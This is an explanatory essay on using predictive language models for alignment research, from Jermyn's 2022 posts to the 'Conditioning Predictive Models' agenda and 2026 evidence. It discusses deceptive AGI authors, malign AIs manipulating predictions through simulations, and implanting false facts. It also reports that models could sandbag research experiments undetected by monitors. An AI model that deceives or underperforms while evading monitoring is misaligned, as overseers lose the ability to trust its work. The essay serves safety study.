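The two suggestions should work better together. With data that end in 2025, we could condition on a chip shortage in 2026 that delays predictors until 2035. That would allow ten years of research, five of them beyond the laboratory's present. The shortage would only have to delay the technology. Jermyn found neither suggestion fully satisfactory alone and hoped someone would find a way to dissolve the problem.

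### Models trained on old text

Jermyn thought that ending the training data before the Internet would probably leave too little of it. Researchers have since trained models on much older text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). It learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

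Luo and colleagues compared two of these with modern models on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on choosing sensible continuations of everyday situations (HellaSwag). Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Model | End of data | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43% | 36% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 51% | 49% |
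| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% |

The better of the two old-text models performs about as well as a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Part of the gap comes from the tests' modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some HellaSwag questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40% and GPT-2 XL fell to 41%.

Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. After seeing examples of Python programs, talkie could write some correct ones, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. Poor transcriptions also hold such models back. Training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple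 cleaning. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

Models trained on old text can write competent English, but so far none is close to being an alignment researcher, and the original ChatGPT was not one either. Jermyn's guess has held up. The predicted researchers of 1930 would also lack computers, which they would have to invent before starting alignment research.

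Keeping later facts out is hard even with such early cutoffs. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the collection dated some journals by their first issue. A few such facts matter little for most purposes, but a model could learn that it exists from a stray document about predictive models.

Jermyn's first option doesn't require going back that far, since the data only have to end some years before the first powerful predictor. Models with such cutoffs already exist, mostly for testing financial forecasts without hindsight. Luo and colleagues cite families with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, trained on about 100 billion tokens per year and with at most 4 billion parameters. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, describes another series, made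 up of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Models with these later cutoffs can use text from the Internet, so the supply of data limits them much less. But they are still small, and they were built to forecast rather than to work through invented histories.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

One could also keep text about AI in the training data but change its content. *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. This suggests a slower kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, in which what people write about AI affects how later AI behaves.

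However, the scores measure how a model behaves, not what it predicts about the world. A well-behaved model could still predict that an AGI in 2035 will be deceptive, and an accurate model should predict this if it is likely. A model that was wrongly optimistic about this might be safer to query, because it would predict honest research even from an AI author. Testing a model's predictions about AGI would mean asking it who wrote the texts it predicts and what those writers wanted.

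## What the later agenda changed, and how the assumptions look now

In January 2023, six months after the post, Jermyn, Hubinger and three co-authors published *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which develops the 2022 posts into a research agenda. They argue that large language models may already be predictive models of the world and that, if so, careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of them.

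The later agenda cites Jermyn's post in two places. The first is a proposal to condition on a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, which would buy time in the same way as Jermyn's export ban. The second is a discussion of ending the training data early, which accepts Jermyn's point that this confines us to the recent past. But the agenda doesn't adopt Jermyn's rule against altered pasts. It describes such pasts as very promising if a model can handle them, and it expresses less confidence than Jermyn that a model can handle the future.

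### Does the model predict the future at all?

A language model learns to predict text that somebody has already collected. If we show it the top of a page dated 2030, it may continue the page as if someone had written it today and given it a future date. Jermyn's request for the Alignment Forum five years from now would then return a present-day imitation, perhaps an April Fools' joke.

Hubinger and colleagues looked for this in GPT-3.5, a family of OpenAI models from 2022. They showed one version newspaper excerpts and asked whether they were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when nothing else in the text pointed to a year. But its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers took the results as weak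 evidence that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They also removed from the paper an example in which a future date had seemed to improve the model's attempt at solving alignment. The model's failure to reject snow in July makes its judgments about dates less reliable as evidence, and the model is now four years old.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" suggests two ways to train a model to predict the future. One is to present the training texts in order of date, so that every step of training is a forecast. However, the next text usually follows within moments, so the model would get little practice at predicting years ahead. The other is to label every training text with its true date and web address. We could then condition on a label with a future date, and the model would have less reason to treat the label as fake.

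Hubinger and colleagues stay neutral on whether to ask the model about the future or about an altered present. The present probably contains fewer powerful AIs. But a full solution to alignment would be more surprising today than in ten years, so a hidden AGI would be a better explanation for one that appeared today. A model that only predicts the present will also never produce work that nobody alive could plausibly do.

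### Asking for no more than humans could do

A record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from two exceptional people in 1990, but from a machine by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift in other fields as AI improves, so conditioning on excellent research will increasingly mean conditioning on an AI author. They saw a hint of this when GPT-3.5 wrote an article titled "The future of AI". Asked to complete a sentence about who had written it, the model named an AI writer, although its fine-tuning may have biased it towards that answer.

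Hubinger and colleagues therefore cap what one can safely request at roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Work beyond that limit has no human explanation, and conditioning can't supply one. The cap is far below the thousands of years of research Jermyn hoped for in his boldest proposal, but they hope it is high enough for the first transformative models to help align later ones.

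"Conditioning Predictive Models" also advises against asking for more than the model can deliver. Suppose a model can write only as well as a good graduate student. If we condition on a breakthrough by the world's best team, the model becomes more likely to predict an AI author, but its output is still only as good as a graduate student's. The paper suggests listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring output quality at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves.

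Even below the cap, predicting humans has a drawback. Models solve hard problems better when they can reason in writing and split the problem into steps. The best steps for a model may differ from the ones a person would choose, so a model that predicts a human's reasoning may split the problem badly. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to making human prediction competitive with other ways of using the same model.

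### When the data might come from a simulation

To predict its data, a model needs some idea of what produces them. Hubinger and colleagues call this source the model's "camera", even when it is a program that collects web pages. Ideally, the model would treat the camera as a particular physical process in our world. But a model that considers every possible source may consider that its data come from a computer simulation. It could then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change it. A malign AI in the future might run many such simulations to influence what the model predicts now.

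Conditioning can't remove this possibility, because anything we show the model could also appear in a simulation. The possibility therefore limits how unlikely a condition may be, just as the chance of an existing AGI does. Ending the training data earlier makes an existing AGI less likely, but doesn't make a simulation less likely. Hubinger and colleagues think we would probably need interpretability tools to check what kind of camera the model has learned.

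### Safe only where AI was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues raise a harder objection to their own approach, which is that it would succeed only in worlds that were going to be fine anyway. Predictions of the coming years are probably safe if misaligned AI is unlikely in that period, but then we have less need of them. We need help badly if misaligned AI is likely, but in that case the predictions are likely to contain work done by misaligned AI.

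One reply is to change the odds inside the prediction by conditioning on events that delay AI, or on evidence that laboratories have adopted a safer way of building it. For example, we could condition on laboratories coordinating better than we expect them to. But conditioning on safer methods requires knowing which methods are safer, and Hubinger and colleagues don't think we know that well enough. They would use this condition mainly as a backup, in case the prediction includes an AI despite other precautions.

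Their other reply builds on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, which recommends moving risk from the more probable kinds of failure to the less probable ones. Suppose there is a 50% risk of running out of time and, independently, a 5% risk that we trust a deceptive prediction. The chance of avoiding both is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. If a bolder query cuts the first risk to 40% and raises the second to 15%, that chance rises to 0.6 × 0.85, or 51%, even though the two risks still add up to 55%.

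This calculation treats the two risks as independent, but the objection is that they rise together. They can still differ because they cover different periods. Suppose, for illustration, that a deceptive AGI has a 2% chance of taking over within five years and a 40% chance within twenty-five. A prediction five years ahead exposes us to the 2%, while the research it yields could reduce the other 38 percentage points. The objection is therefore weak while the danger is distant. If the whole 40% falls within the next five years, the query carries as much risk as it was supposed to prevent.

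Predicted researchers also have an easier task than real ones, because they only have to find a solution, and we can carry it out. So predicting a world after a nuclear war could be useful even if its survivors couldn't use their own findings.

All of this assumes disciplined users. Even at a careful laboratory, someone might idly ask a model what a share will cost when they retire, which requires it to predict a world decades away. Hubinger and colleagues add that every strange action we take on a model's advice makes our world look stranger to later models. Those models may then assign a higher probability to a manipulative AI, which limits how unlikely the conditions we give them can safely be.

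### What models infer from evidence

Conditioning depends on a model inferring from an observation what kind of world produced it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects several cases in which fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, made models behave as if they had drawn this kind of inference. In one, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. It behaved as if the old names were evidence that its speaker lived in the nineteenth century.

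In another case, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training did not have this broad effect. Bayesian reasoning would predict this difference, because unrequested security holes are evidence of a malicious author, while requested ones are evidence of someone following instructions.

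These results support part of Jermyn's assumption, but they don't rule out the commenter's suspicion that an invented history merely primes the model. Old bird names and old facts about the United States appear in books from the same period, so a model could connect them without working out a date. The models also inferred only a speaker's character and era, which is much less than five years of events.

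In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models absorb false facts. They used 24 false facts, ranging from an altered law of gravity to invented events just before or after the end of the model's training data. They gave some models the fact in a prompt and trained others on synthetic documents that mentioned it. They then asked questions several steps removed from the fact. For instance, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

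Prompting and training on documents both changed the models' estimates. But the prompted models often abandoned the false fact when another model argued against it, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it. Jermyn's conditions would usually be prompts, so a long prediction could give the model many chances to drop them. Hubinger and colleagues had already proposed fine-tuning on observations that are too long to fit in a prompt.

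The type of fact also mattered. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish them using the model's internal activity. The classifier recognized most of the false facts it had not been trained on, but missed several invented events from around the end of the model's training data. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle. These results fit Jermyn's restriction to futures quite well, since no training data contradicts an event after the cut-off. They also suggest he could have allowed plausible changes to the very recent past.

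*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) is less encouraging. Training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behavior on other tasks. Opinions on social issues are roughly comparable to events. Still, if conditioning a model on a chip ban changed only its predictions about the ban, it would predict that AI laboratories carry on as before.

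### Is a trained assistant still a predictor?

Jermyn assumed a model that only tries to predict. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect pretraining to produce such a model. "Predict the next word" is a very simple goal to add once a model knows a lot about the world. "Satisfy human preferences" takes much more to specify, so training towards it gives a bigger advantage to a model that has some simple goal of its own and only pretends to have the intended one.

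But companies then fine-tune their models, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether the result is still a predictive model with a condition built in, or something closer to an agent pursuing reward. They point to a mathematical result by Tomek Korbak and Ethan Perez about training that also penalizes the model for moving away from its original predictions. If the original model gives a text *x* the probability π(*x*), and *x* earns the reward *r*(*x*), the ideal result of this training is

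π′(*x*) ∝ π(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the Bayesian formula for conditioning, with the reward in the place of the evidence. If β is 0.5, for example, one extra point of reward makes a text about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others.

Even in this ideal case, we may not know what the condition means. Rewarding helpfulness could lead the model to predict a helpful AI or one that pretends to be helpful. Real training may also depart from the ideal, for example by keeping only the goal-seeking machinery that the model uses to predict people.

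Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Marks and colleagues argue that an AI assistant is largely a character whose words the model predicts, and that fine-tuning selects and refines this character. Outside a conversation, the fine-tuned models still mostly behave like predictors. When a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual chat formatting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were a line in a programmer's notebook file.

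A coin-toss test gave a different result. In an unfinished message, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a dice problem if a coin lands heads, or to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model predicted heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. It favored the more pleasant task across 50 variants, including some that swapped heads and tails. Before fine-tuning, the same model typically gave each side about 50%.

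This resembles Treutlein's example of a model that prefers the word "banana", because a preference has influenced a prediction. A forecast of the Alignment Forum might be biased in the same way toward research the assistant likes, and it would be harder to detect because, unlike a fair coin, the forum has no known probabilities to compare with the forecast. Marks and colleagues conclude that treating fine-tuning purely as conditioning is somewhat too strong. They think much heavier fine-tuning could make this view less accurate still, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

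### Research by AI agents

Hubinger and colleagues advised having models predict humans. They considered predicting an AI highly unsafe, since the predicted AI may not be safe. Companies have instead built their products around an AI character. Marks and colleagues give an example of how such a character can pick up traits from fiction. When someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in paperclips, the standard goal of misaligned AI in stories. They propose adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, to improve the predicted AI rather than avoid predicting one.

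Research has moved in the same direction. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Such agents have an advantage over any predicted researcher because they see the results of real experiments, while a predictive model can only guess the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

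They don't escape Jermyn's original worry, however, because a deceptive AI already working in the lab could influence us directly instead of through a prediction. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its models could subtly underperform in machine learning experiments and research decisions without simple AI monitors noticing.

In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn said he expected generative models to remain the state of the art until AI became dangerous. As he expected, developers still build the leading systems by first training them to predict text. But they now turn these predictors into agents and give them tasks, so his queries have not become a common way to do research.

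Jermyn's simplest query has also become harder to use. In 2022, he could ask a model to predict the forum five years ahead and worry about a small chance that an AGI had written some of the posts. Today, an accurate prediction of the forum in 2031 should include a lot of work by AI. Most of that work might be honest, but to rely on it, we would have to know that the AIs of the next five years are aligned, and we wanted the research to help us establish that.

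Predicting less far ahead no longer avoids research done by AI, because AI will do some of next month's research too. We could condition on human names appearing above the posts, but people also sign text that AI has drafted. Another option is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a few missed documents would undermine this, and that a malign superintelligence could get humans to write what it wants. The remaining option is to use models whose training data end before AI began doing research, but the five years of mostly human work they could predict have already passed.
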